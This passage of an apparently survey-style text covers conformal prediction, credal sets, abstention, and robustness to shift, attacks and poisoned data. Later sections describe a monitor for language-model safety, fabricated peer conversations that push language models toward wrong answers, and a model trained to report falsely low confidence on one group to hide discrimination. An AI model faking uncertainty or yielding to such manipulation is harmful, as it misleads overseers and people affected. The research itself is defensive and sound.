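Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* that a conformal set is a certificate about the procedure that produced it, and does not supply the probabilities needed for further reasoning. In their view, a doctor who reads "{A, B}, 80%" would be wrong to conclude that the patient has A or B with a probability of 80% and to reason from there.

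Suppose a blood test gives a result three times as likely with B as with any other condition. Someone with the five label probabilities can multiply B's 0.30 by three and rescale, which raises B to 56%, ahead of A. The set {A, B} alone is not enough for this calculation, because it does not divide its 80% between the two labels.

A conformal set also depends on which other patients a clinic has. Datta and colleagues prove that two populations can have the same label probabilities for every input and still give the same input different sets. With four equally common groups of images, a 90% target and a large calibration set, the running example gets {A, B, C}. At a second clinic, nine in ten images come from the easiest group, with a top probability of 0.98, and the rest resemble the running example. Returning only the top label covers 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50% = 93% of its patients, so the same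 image gets {A}. Both clinics meet their target, but the second leaves out B even though the patient's chance of having B is the same at both.

The paper's other main argument concerns repeated updating. Conformal prediction relies on a new score being equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones. For measurements without inputs, a third measurement has a one-in-three chance each of falling below, between or above the first two. Harold Jeffreys proposed this in 1939 as a statement of belief, and Ronald Fisher objected that it was meaningful only as a frequency over repeated samples.

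In 1975, David Lane and William Sudderth showed that if someone holds such beliefs after every new measurement, there is an infinite series of bets that each look favourable when they come up but together guarantee a loss. Datta and colleagues extend this result to conformal prediction. They also prove that no ordinary probability distribution over an infinite exchangeable sequence produces these probabilities at every step.

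The betting result applies only when someone converts conformal sets into probabilities, which Datta and colleagues acknowledge conformal prediction does not require. The result does not affect the coverage guarantee. For a classifier, the dependence on other patients is the more practical objection, because it arises as soon as anyone uses the set. Datta and colleagues recommend conformal prediction as a final check on a system's output. Any later step that involves combining evidence or planning ahead should use the probability model.

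### The credal set behind a conformal set

There is nevertheless a precise link between conformal sets and imprecise probability, the theory behind credal classifiers. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, build on a way of turning conformal p-values into a credal set:

1. Calculate the p-value of each label. In the running example these are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D and E.
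2. Raise the largest p-value to 1.
3. Include every distribution that gives each group of labels a probability no higher than the largest p-value in the group.

In the running example, {B, C, D, E} can have probability at most 0.3, so A must have probability at least 0.7. Similarly, {A, B} must have at least 0.8 and {A, B, C} at least 0.9.

Caprio and co-authors prove that the conformal set for error rate α is the smallest set to which every distribution in this credal set gives a probability of at least 1 − α. At α = 0.2, this set is {A, B}. Their proof covers full conformal prediction, and *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* extends it to the split version. However, raising the largest p-value replaces every empty set with a single label and so removes a possible warning.

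The link does not refute Datta and colleagues, because this credal set may exclude the true label probabilities. The classifier gives A a probability of 0.50, but every distribution in the credal set gives it at least 0.70. If the classifier's estimates are accurate, the set excludes the true probabilities for this patient. This can happen because the p-values compare the patient's scores with those of other patients and need not match the label probabilities for one image.

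The coverage guarantee does not imply that the credal set contains the true distribution, although Caprio and colleagues conclude that the set contains it in a setting with measurements but no inputs. If the score is the measurement itself, the conformal set for ten measurements and a 90% target contains every value up to the largest of the ten. The probability that the next measurement falls in that range is below 90% for 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of samples. For those samples, the true distribution lies outside the credal set.

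The width of this credal set is the largest difference between the probabilities that two of its distributions give to the same group of labels. It equals the second-largest p-value, which is 0.3 in the running example. With n calibration examples the width is at least 1/(n + 1), and if labels are ambiguous it can stay well above zero however much data there is. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* therefore treats it as a measure of total uncertainty. By contrast, the intervals in Walley's model narrow to a point as cases accumulate, even when the labels are ambiguous.

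### Bernoulli prediction sets

One can also start with a credal set and look for the smallest label set with enough coverage, instead of deriving the credal set from conformal prediction. Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, give an example with three labels, where A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C at most 0.1. A and B together therefore have a probability of at least 0.9. If the intervals are right, {A, B} has at least 90% coverage for that input, not just on average. A single distribution from the credal set could not justify this, because it includes no information about its possible error.

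Their general method gives each label k a probability b_k of joining the set, which is why they call the result a Bernoulli prediction set. It chooses these probabilities to minimise the expected set size,

Σ b_k, subject to Σ b_k p_k ≥ 1 − α for every distribution p in the credal set.

For a credal set built from several networks, checking the networks' own predictions is enough, which makes the problem a linear program.

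In the running example, the three networks give {A, B} probabilities of 0.82, 0.78 and 0.80. For 80% coverage, the average prediction would justify returning {A, B} every time. Network 2 falls 0.02 short of that target and gives C a probability of 0.14, so the Bernoulli set always includes A and B and adds C one time in seven. Two patients with identical images could therefore get different lists. A clinic that finds this unacceptable could always include C, which would raise coverage but also lengthen the list.

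When the credal set is a single distribution, the method gives the same sets as APS with exact probabilities. Shrinking a credal set never increases the method's expected set size, but it can increase the expected size when the networks are averaged and APS is then applied. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a credal set with a smaller one inside it reduced the expected size of the Bernoulli set from 2.49 labels to 2.28, but increased that of the APS set from 2 to 2.23.

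The method avoids the impossibility result for conditional coverage by assuming that the credal set contains the true label probabilities. If nobody knows whether this assumption holds, Javanmardi and colleagues calibrate the method on inputs with known label distributions. They raise the required probability until enough of these inputs have at least 90% coverage. If the goal is to reach that coverage on 90% of inputs, 90 of 99 calibration inputs must have it.

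The tests used CIFAR-10, the sentence pairs of ChaosNLI, and QualityMRI, a set of medical images with two labels. The credal sets came from ensembles of 12 networks. "Reached" is the share of inputs with at least 90% coverage, judged by human votes, and "size" is the average number of labels.

| Calibration | CIFAR-10: reached | Size | ChaosNLI: reached | Size | QualityMRI: reached | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
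| None | 52% | 1.09 | 61% | 2.00 | 33% | 1.36 |
| Known label distributions | 90% | 1.45 | 91% | 2.40 | 94% | 1.93 |
| One recorded label per input | 52% | 1.09 | 90% | 2.35 | 77% | 1.81 |

Without calibration, average coverage on CIFAR-10 was exactly 90%, but almost half the images had coverage below that level, which would not have been visible in the average. Calibration with known label distributions brought all three datasets to the target coverage, but on QualityMRI it did so by returning both labels for nearly every image.

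Most datasets have only one recorded label per input. Calibrating as if that label had a probability of 1 worked on ChaosNLI but had no effect on CIFAR-10. The uncalibrated CIFAR-10 sets already contained the recorded label about 90% of the time, so there was no shortfall to correct.

Javanmardi and colleagues say that tens to a few hundred calibration inputs are often enough, and that training can use ordinary labels. Most of the work is in collecting the votes. A hundred images with 50 votes each, as in the CIFAR-10 data, require 5,000 judgements, which would be a lot to ask of dermatologists.

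At least 90% of inputs should have at least 90% coverage, so the guaranteed overall coverage is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The overall coverage observed in the experiments was between 95% and 99%.

### Conformalised credal sets

Calibration can also come earlier, when building the credal set. The method in Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, is conformal prediction with a whole label distribution in place of a label:

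1. Train a network to predict the distribution of labels for each input.
2. On calibration inputs with known distributions, measure the distance between the predicted distribution and the true one.
3. Choose a threshold from these distances with the usual conformal formula.
4. For a new input, return every distribution within that distance of the prediction.

If calibration and test inputs are exchangeable, the resulting credal set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α, though only on average over inputs. Credal classifiers normally have to assume that the set contains the true distribution.

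Suppose the threshold is a total variation distance of 0.12. In the running example, A's probability then ranges from 0.38 to 0.62, B's from 0.18 to 0.42 and C's from 0 to 0.24. Interval dominance returns {A, B}. But the probability of {A, B} could be as low as 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68, so a user who wants at least 0.80 under every distribution in the set needs {A, B, C}.

The same distance applies to every input, so the credal set does not widen for images unlike the network's training data. An alternative score lets the set's shape vary from input to input. For this score, the network predicts a distribution over possible label distributions, and the credal set contains the label distributions with a high enough relative likelihood.

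Javanmardi and colleagues' 2025 experiments show what this validity costs. They combined conformalised credal sets with Bernoulli sets on CIFAR-10, again with a target of 90% coverage:

| Credal sets that contain the true distribution | Images with at least 90% coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 6.55 |
| 80% | 93% | 1.72 |
| 70% | 84% | 1.18 |

In the first row, the sets contain more than six of the ten labels on average. The other rows show that a Bernoulli set can have enough coverage even when its credal set misses the true distribution, so requiring 90% valid credal sets makes the label sets larger than necessary here. On QualityMRI, the average size was 1.80 and the coverage 90% at all three levels. The method gives this result when the credal set doesn't determine which of two labels is more probable, because it then includes each label with a probability of 0.9,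 whatever the image shows.

*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) uses a different score and returns a fixed label set, the smallest one with probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the credal set. The label set's coverage is at least (1 − δ)(1 − α), because the credal set may miss the true distribution. For 90% coverage, δ and α can both be 5%, which gives 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%.

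The paper proves that these sets are never larger than those from an earlier method for ambiguous labels. This doesn't establish the abstract's claim that they are smaller than classical conformal sets, because the earlier method generally gives larger sets than ordinary conformal prediction adapted to such labels. The published algorithm checks every possible subset of labels, so it is impractical when there are many labels, and the main experiments had three.

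Both methods treat expert votes as the true label distribution. If the votes come from a few annotators with a shared bias, the guarantee applies to the labels those annotators would give, which may be distributed differently from the patients' actual conditions.

### Accepting only some conformal predictions

The simplest way to combine conformal prediction with rejection is to accept only sets with one label. The accepted answers can then be wrong more often than the chosen error rate (see the previous section). *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by using the p-values directly.

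They return the label with the highest p-value and define its confidence as 1 minus the second-highest p-value. The running example gets A with a confidence of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Suppose a clinic accepts only answers with a confidence of at least λ. If an accepted answer is wrong, the true label has at most the second-highest p-value, which is no more than 1 − λ. A true label has such a low p-value with a probability of at most 1 − λ. Among n patients, the expected number of wrong accepted answers is therefore at most n(1 − λ). If the clinic accepts m answers, the estimated error rate is

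n(1 − λ)/m.

For example, if 600 of 1,000 patients have a confidence of at least 0.98, the expected number of errors is at most 20, and the estimated error rate among the 600 is 20/600, or 3.3%. Johansson and colleagues present the formula as an exact estimate. The estimate is too high when some accepted inputs have low p-values for every label, including the true one, because the top label may still be correct. It is also an average over calibration sets, so it can be too low when the calibration set is small or unlucky.

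The formula requires a batch of patients, since m depends on how many of them pass the threshold. A clinic that sees patients one at a time could use earlier patients to estimate the share who pass, without needing their diagnoses.

The researchers tested decision trees and random forests on ten datasets with two labels, rejecting from 10% to 90% of the inputs. On German credit data, the uncalibrated models overestimated their accuracy at every rejection rate, while the conformal estimates were almost exact. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to turn a model's scores into calibrated probabilities, gave estimates reasonably close to the true accuracy. On blood-donation data, Platt scaling's estimates were too optimistic at high rejection rates. Conformal calibration used a third of the training data. When no inputs were rejected, random forests were on average 83.3% accurate with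 conformal calibration and 84.0% accurate without it.

The method can also estimate precision, the share of answers naming a particular label that are correct, if it is calibrated separately for each predicted label. Calibrating this way addresses the problem in Zwart's toxicity data, where calibrating by true label left many answers naming the rare label wrong.

A stricter guarantee limits the error rate among accepted answers to α with high probability. This is harder than ordinary conformal risk control because changing the threshold changes both the number of errors and the number of answers. Yu and Liu avoid estimating the ratio of errors to answers by giving each calibration example a value of 0 if the system refuses it, or its loss minus α if the system answers. The average of these values is negative exactly when the error rate among the answers is below α.

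Suppose a system answers 4,000 of 10,000 images and gets 120 wrong, an error rate of 3%, and the limit is 5%. The average value is (120 − 0.05 × 4,000)/10,000 = −0.008. A standard bound that uses only the range of the values adds a margin of 0.012 at 95% confidence, so it cannot confirm that the true average is negative. A bound that also uses their variance adds only 0.004, which is enough. Most of the values are 0 or −0.05, so they vary much less than their range allows. (These margins are for one setting chosen in advance. Testing a grid of settings, as Yu and Liu do, requires wider ones.)

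The benefit is largest when the system answers rarely. On ImageNet, Yu and Liu's bounds were about ten times as tight as those of a comparable method, but the two methods' bounds were equally tight when the system answered as often as possible. An earlier form of selective conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as one of its two thresholds changes. Yu and Liu's method doesn't require this, but it assumes independent examples from one distribution and needs separate data for training, choosing the grid and certifying the result.

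### Conformal abstention for language models

A company that runs a chatbot rarely has a calibration set of questions with correct answers, but its users may rate its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, use these ratings to learn when a language model should reply "I don't know". Their method doesn't assume that questions come from a fixed distribution, and it allows for an opponent who chooses each question after studying the system's earlier replies.

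The method starts with a list of possible confidence thresholds. For each question, it draws one at random, favouring those that have done well so far. The model answers if its confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". The method then assigns the threshold a loss. Before rescaling, this loss is 0 for a right answer, λ for a wrong one and 1 + λα for a refusal, where α is the target error rate among answers.

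With λ = 100 and α = 0.1, the loss is 100 for an error and 11 for a refusal, which is Chow's rule with c = 0.11. Chow's rule limits the risk of each answer, so the average error rate may be well below the target, and the model may refuse more often than the target requires.

User feedback normally gives information only about the threshold that the method sampled. Lee and colleagues use it to learn about other thresholds too. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8 and gets a thumbs down, every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same answer and the same feedback, so the method can update all of them. If the model refuses at that confidence, every threshold above 0.8 would also have led to a refusal, but nobody finds out whether the withheld answer was right.

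This shortcut matters because such methods learn slowly. Regret is the total loss minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight. For T questions and H thresholds, the upper bound on expected regret grows like √(T ln H) with the shortcut and √(TH ln H) without it. For 10,000 questions and 100 thresholds, these are about 215 and 2,146, ignoring constant factors.

Lee and colleagues convert the limit on regret into a limit on excess errors, meaning the number of wrong answers minus α times the number of answers, where α is the target error rate. Over T questions, the excess grows no faster than √T, so with a hundred times as many questions, the limit per question is ten times smaller. The guarantee is weaker for a model that seldom answers. If the limit is 200 excess errors over 10,000 questions, the error rate among answers can exceed the target by up to 4 percentage points when the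 model answers 5,000 questions, but by up to 40 points when it answers 500.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 on two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and Natural Questions) and in conversations between two simulated agents. Some tests drew questions from a fixed source, and others changed the source or chose questions adversarially. They report that the method controlled the error rate among answers while refusing reasonably few questions. But it relies on users to judge answers correctly. If they give a thumbs up to a convincing falsehood, the method counts it as correct and learns to allow more answers like it.

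## Changed data and deliberate attacks

After a hospital calibrates a classifier, it may replace its scanner, start treating different patients or receive images that someone has altered. Such changes can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a system and the data it receives in use. An attack is a shift that someone designs to cause errors or refusals.

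Each kind of cautious classifier fails for a different reason. Rejection rules and utility-based sets fail when the model is confident but wrong, as happened when Zhang and colleagues tested chest X-ray networks on images from a second hospital. Credal classifiers fail when the credal set misses the true label probabilities. Models trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer, which leaves the credal set narrow, as with the older methods in Löhr and colleagues' tests on corrupted blood-cell images. A conformal predictor can fail even with exact label probabilities, because its threshold may be out of date.

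### How a change of patients lowers coverage

One clinic in the previous section had nine easy images for every hard one like the running example, and returning only the top label gave it 93% coverage, above its 90% target. Suppose a neighbouring hospital starts referring its difficult cases, and hard images rise to half of the total. The top label is right for 98% of easy images and 50% of hard ones, so with the same threshold coverage falls to

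0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 50% = 74%.

Every patient still gets exactly one label, so the sets don't reveal the change. Chow's rule would still work, because each image's probabilities are as accurate as before. A new scanner that distorted the probabilities would harm both methods.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a changed mix of inputs. As Hu and Su (2026) explain in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, it gives each calibration example the weight

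w(x) = (probability of x in the new data) / (probability of x in the calibration data).

At the clinic, each easy image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each hard one 0.5/0.1 = 5. The threshold moves to the score at which the cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total. Hard images then get {A, B, C}, and coverage rises to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 92% = 95%. Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. By a standard formula, 1,000 images weighted this way provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

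The clinic can estimate the weights without new diagnoses, but it needs enough new images. It must also assume that the label probabilities for any given image have not changed. If the new images include a kind that the calibration set lacks, no weighting of the old images can represent it.

### Thresholds that follow the data

If the clinic learns each patient's diagnosis soon after the prediction, it can keep adjusting the threshold. For a 90% target, it could raise it by 0.09 after every miss and lower it by 0.01 after every success. These steps cancel out when one set in ten misses. Once the threshold passes 1, every label enters the set and misses stop, so the threshold can't drift far. After 1,100 patients, the share of misses is therefore within one percentage point of 10%, whatever order the patients arrive in and however much they change.

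This guarantee concerns the whole sequence. Most of the 110 or so misses could fall in the weeks after a scanner was replaced.

Feedback may also be missing for exactly the predictions that people act on. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) consider a system that either returns a set or hands the input to an expert, and receives the true label only when it uses the expert. One of their examples is a language model's cheap safety monitor, which passes some inputs to a person or a stronger model.

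Their method hands over a random share of inputs for labelling. Each returned label shows how every possible threshold would have done on that input, and the method favours strict thresholds that would still have covered the true label. A threshold that admits every label would get a reward of β each time, where β is chosen by the user. The method's reward is almost as high as that of the best fixed threshold, and a covered label adds at most 1, so the method's expected coverage can't be far below β.

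For T inputs, the expected share handed over is 1/∛T, so a million inputs would lead to an expected 10,000 handovers. With 100 possible thresholds, and counting every handover as a miss, expected coverage would then be at most 5.3 percentage points below β. With 1,000 inputs and the same thresholds, the shortfall could be as large as 53 points, so the guarantee is useful only for long sequences. It also assumes that nobody chooses later inputs in response to the system's earlier answers.

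### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

Adjusting a threshold does not help when a patient's disease is not among the classifier's labels. The classifier needs a score for how well an input matches each known label, which ordinary label probabilities do not provide. BCOPS, a conformal method, compares an input with the training examples of each label and leaves out the labels whose examples the input does not resemble. It abstains if no label remains. With 95% coverage for each label, an input that belongs to a known label gets an empty set at most 5% of the time. BCOPS does not guarantee how often other inputs get an empty set, because they may resemble a known label.

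De Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, trained BCOPS on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested it on all ten digits. When they assigned random labels to about 10% of the training images, the method refused far fewer of the unfamiliar digits. Average coverage for the familiar digits almost never fell below 95%, perhaps because the sets now contained most of the labels. A user who checked only coverage would therefore not notice that the method was refusing fewer unfamiliar inputs.

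Rare but valid cases cause a different problem, because they can occur without a shift and need not look unfamiliar. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, estimate how common such cases are by counting the conditions that appear only once in a sample. If 300 of 1,000 patients each have a combination of age, diagnosis and scanner that no other patient in the sample has, about 30% of future patients will have a combination that is missing from the sample. From a set of 275 hospital admissions, they estimate that about 95% of future cases will fall under conditions with fewer than five examples. Such figures depend heavily on how finely the conditions are divided. Conformal sets can meet their overall target even when most of their errors are on patients with rare conditions.

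### Inputs altered by an attacker

Attackers can often alter a classifier's output with changes to the input too small for a person to notice. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that very small changes to CIFAR-10 images brought the coverage of ordinary conformal sets close to zero.

Robust conformal prediction keeps the coverage guarantee for every alteration up to a chosen size. It requires a limit on how much such an alteration can change a label's score. In the running example with a 20% error rate, the usual threshold is 0.74. If the limit is 0.15, a true label that scores at most 0.74 on the original image scores at most 0.89 on the altered one, so a threshold of 0.89 keeps it in the set. Coverage under attack is therefore at least 80%, the level that ordinary conformal prediction guarantees on unaltered images.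 Condition C scores 0.88, so the set grows from {A, B} to {A, B, C}.

The hard part is finding the limit, because a small change to an image can move a neural network's score a long way. Randomised smoothing gets around this by adding random noise to many copies of the image and counting how often a label passes a fixed score. If it passes on a share p of the noisy copies of the original image, it passes on at least

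Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

of the noisy copies of the altered one. Here r is the size of the alteration, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a share of 60% can fall no lower than 40%. The classifier can therefore calibrate with a requirement of 60% and accept labels at 40%. The formula holds for any network, including one whose internal workings are hidden.

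Earlier smoothing methods needed up to 10,000 noisy copies per image, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this to about 150 for CIFAR-10. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) needs only one. It applies the formula to coverage itself instead of to each label's share. For 90% coverage under attacks of size 0.25, it calibrates for 96.3%, because such an attack can reduce that coverage to 90% at worst. With a large ImageNet model, processing 1,000 images takes 33 seconds with one copy per image and 71 minutes with 128.

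The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for guaranteed 90% coverage under attack, with σ = 0.5. The second column comes from the formula.

| Largest alteration | Calibrated for | Coverage without an attack | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 92.1% | 2.7 |
| 0.12 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 96.6% | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 100% | 10 |

An alteration of 0.25, spread evenly, changes each colour value by only about one level out of 255. Protecting against it still requires sets that average almost four of the ten labels, whether or not anyone attacks. On ImageNet, sets that protect against an alteration of 0.06 averaged 14 labels. These figures come from an older type of network, and stronger models gave smaller sets.

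The jump to ten labels in the last row probably comes from a shortage of calibration data. An error rate of 0.27% requires about 370 calibration images, but each run used about 205. With more images, the sets might have been smaller.

The single-copy method can also give the same image noticeably different sets on different runs, and an attacker who knows the random noise in advance can break its guarantee.

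Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a variant whose guarantee holds for most alterations rather than for the worst one. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration images so that the threshold reflects attacked scores. If the real attack has the same strength, coverage is close to the target. For a range of nearby strengths, coverage stays within a band such as 87% to 93%. Calibrating with a stronger attack moves this range of strengths upwards but does not widen it, so the user needs a fair idea of what the attacker will do. The experiments used a simple one-step attack, and a better attack of the same strength could lower coverage further.

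In some settings the attacker controls only part of the input. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses this limit for network traffic by computing the score from a representation that the attacker's permitted changes do not affect.

### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

A spammer may paste a large coloured rectangle over an explicit image to get it past a filter. Guarantees that assume a limit on the size of alterations don't cover this attack. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the limit and lets the attacker submit any inputs. No classifier can label all such inputs correctly, but one that may abstain can still guarantee few errors.

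Judging each input separately would not be enough, because an attacker who finds a single error can submit the same input thousands of times. The algorithm, called Rejectron, therefore looks at the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering any of them:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. In a known family of classifiers, look for one that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
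3. Refuse all inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the inputs that remain, and stop when it finds nothing.

The true labelling rule belongs to the family and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs it still answers, the search would find the true rule or another classifier that qualifies, and the algorithm would continue. So when the algorithm stops, that share is at most ε. The algorithm also never refuses a training example, so it refuses few new inputs from the same source.

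In the earlier blood-test example, El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error method abstains on every reading in the gap between 4.1 and 4.6. Rejectron can answer there as long as few test readings fall in the gap, but it starts abstaining if an attacker submits many readings in that range.

With n training examples and n test inputs, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

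where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, ε is 17% with 10,000 training examples and 2% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some families, no algorithm can avoid a limit that shrinks only with √(d/n). Ordinary learning, without shift, has limits that shrink roughly with d/n.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions: there are two labels, the true rule belongs to a known family, and the rule stays the same between training and use. If even the best classifier in the family is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below about √η, ignoring constants, or 10% when η = 1%.

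The limit on refusals applies only to unaltered inputs from the training distribution, so the classifier may refuse everything the attacker submits. The limit on errors is a share of all test inputs, including those the classifier refuses. If ε is 2% and the classifier answers only a tenth of the inputs, up to 20% of its answers could be wrong.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also poison the training data by altering or adding examples so that the model later makes mistakes. Adding correctly labeled examples does not weaken Rejectron's guarantee, because they can only rule out wrong classifiers. Wrong labels are more dangerous because they can rule out the correct classifier.

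Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma proposed robustly reliable learners for this problem in 2022. Such a learner returns a label and a number. If the true rule belongs to the known family and the attacker altered no more than that number of training examples, the label is correct.

In the blood-test example, suppose the three highest readings from healthy patients are 3.8, 4.0 and 4.1, and the three lowest from sick patients are 4.6, 4.7 and 5.0. For a new patient with a reading of 4.8, "healthy" could be right only if the cutoff were at least 4.8, which would make the examples at 4.6 and 4.7 false. The attacker would have had to alter both, so "sick" is certain to be correct if at most one example was altered. For a reading of 5.2, "sick" is certain to be correct even if two were altered. At 4.3, either label is possible even with clean data, so the learner refuses. To guard against two altered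 examples, the learner must refuse all readings between 3.8 and 5.0.

This counting argument is of little use for a large neural network, which can represent so many functions that another answer may be possible with few or no altered examples. A more practical defence splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each, so that one poisoned example can affect only one model. If 35 of 50 models choose A and 15 choose B, an attacker needs at least ten poisoned examples to produce a tie. Qian and Xing cite a conformal method that aggregates models in this way and gives guarantees against both poisoned training data and altered test inputs. However, each model is trained on less data, so it is likely to be less accurate.

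### When other models agree on a wrong answer

A language model may be given other models' answers before it produces its own. Hu and Su tested how this affects conformal sets, using four small open models and multiple-choice questions. They calibrated the sets for 90% coverage with each model answering alone, then showed each model a fabricated conversation in which several others all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell to 73.9%. In one run, the true answer dropped out of the set on 19.8% of questions and entered it on 3.2%, which lowered coverage by 16.6 percentage points.

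Some models were much more vulnerable than others. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for Gemma-2-9B. The larger Qwen2.5-32B reached only 63%, so size alone did not protect a model. These models are far behind current ones, which may behave differently.

Weighted conformal prediction can't repair this loss. The model's scores have changed but the questions have not, so every weight is 1. Treating the conversation as part of the input doesn't help, because the attacker can rewrite it at any time, which leaves no stable new distribution from which to estimate weights.

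A targeted attack can also be hard to detect from overall coverage. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and applied the pressure only to the 10% of questions on which the combined system was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

Calibrating on conversations with misleading peers restored average coverage to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. If the system acted only on single-answer sets, it acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% with no misleading peers and the original threshold. Recalibrating this way also requires the defender to know in advance what kind of pressure to expect.

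### When caution causes the harm

An attacker who can't make a cautious classifier give wrong answers may still be able to make it useless. Rejectron's guarantee allows it to refuse all altered inputs, which someone then has to handle.

Conformal sets are open to a similar attack through the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If an attacker relabels 100 clear images of condition A as E, the scores of those images all move close to 1, and so does the threshold. Almost every label is then included in every patient's set. Coverage is close to 100%, so a hospital has to monitor set sizes as well as coverage to detect the attack.

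Abstaining can do harm even when there is no attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training images showed mostly light-skinned people. A classifier that abstained on unfamiliar faces would make fewer errors, but it would deny the service mainly to dark-skinned people. The researchers recommend collecting more diverse data, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

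An operator can also create such a pattern on purpose. Rabanser shows how to train a model that reports artificially low confidence on a chosen group of inputs while its overall accuracy stays high. A lender could use this to turn away applicants from one neighbourhood and give the model's low confidence as the reason.

His defence checks whether the model's confidence is too low for its actual accuracy. Suppose the model reports a confidence of 0.60 for 200 people from the neighbourhood in a reference dataset. If that confidence matched the model's accuracy, about 120 of the predictions would be right. If 190 are right, the uncertainty is false. The lender could still show auditors one model and use another, so the defence adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing the data behind it. The lender can then keep the model secret while proving that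 the audited model made the decisions. The audit can detect false uncertainty only if the reference data include enough people from the targeted group, so the lender should not choose the data.

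## What people and institutions do with sets and refusals

A set that contains the true label helps only if someone acts well on it. Ding and colleagues describe two imaginary users at opposite extremes. A perfect verifier recognises the true label whenever it is in the set, so the verifier's accuracy equals the set's coverage. A random guesser is equally likely to pick any label in the set, so the guesser's accuracy equals the set's average discounted accuracy. Every added label helps the verifier and hurts the guesser. In the running example, if the probabilities are accurate, returning {A, B, C} instead of {A} raises the verifier's accuracy from 50% to 92% and lowers the guesser's from 50% to 31%.

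A clinic that can run a laboratory test for each candidate condition is close to the verifier, while a doctor choosing from the list by eye is somewhere in between. A plain conformal set doesn't show that doctor that A is likelier than B. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the relationship between coverage guarantees and people's goals "murky". They argue that sets should be judged by how much they improve decisions.

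### Experiments with prediction sets

For the main experiment in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 people online and gave each person one of three tasks. For each task, one group of 50 worked without help, another saw the network's three most probable labels, and a third saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the three-label lists.

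| Task | Possible labels | Average conformal set | Coverage | Network's top label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, visible for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 1.7 | 94% | 83% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 2.5 | 92% | 67% |
| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 20 | 1.8 | 98% | 91% |

People given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people given three labels or no help. On the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. When the researchers repeated this test with a less well tuned procedure, the average set grew from 2.5 labels to 2.8 and accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets had a single label. The sets had no consistent effect on speed, and made people clearly faster only on the names task.

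The experiment also casts doubt on whether adding a person was worthwhile. On the emotions and names tasks, the network's top label was right more often than people with sets. On the emotions task, people took 92% of their answers from the set, in line with its coverage, but only 59% of their answers were right. Most of their mistakes were therefore wrong choices from a set that contained the right answer. For objects that the network recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with sets tended to do worse than people without them.

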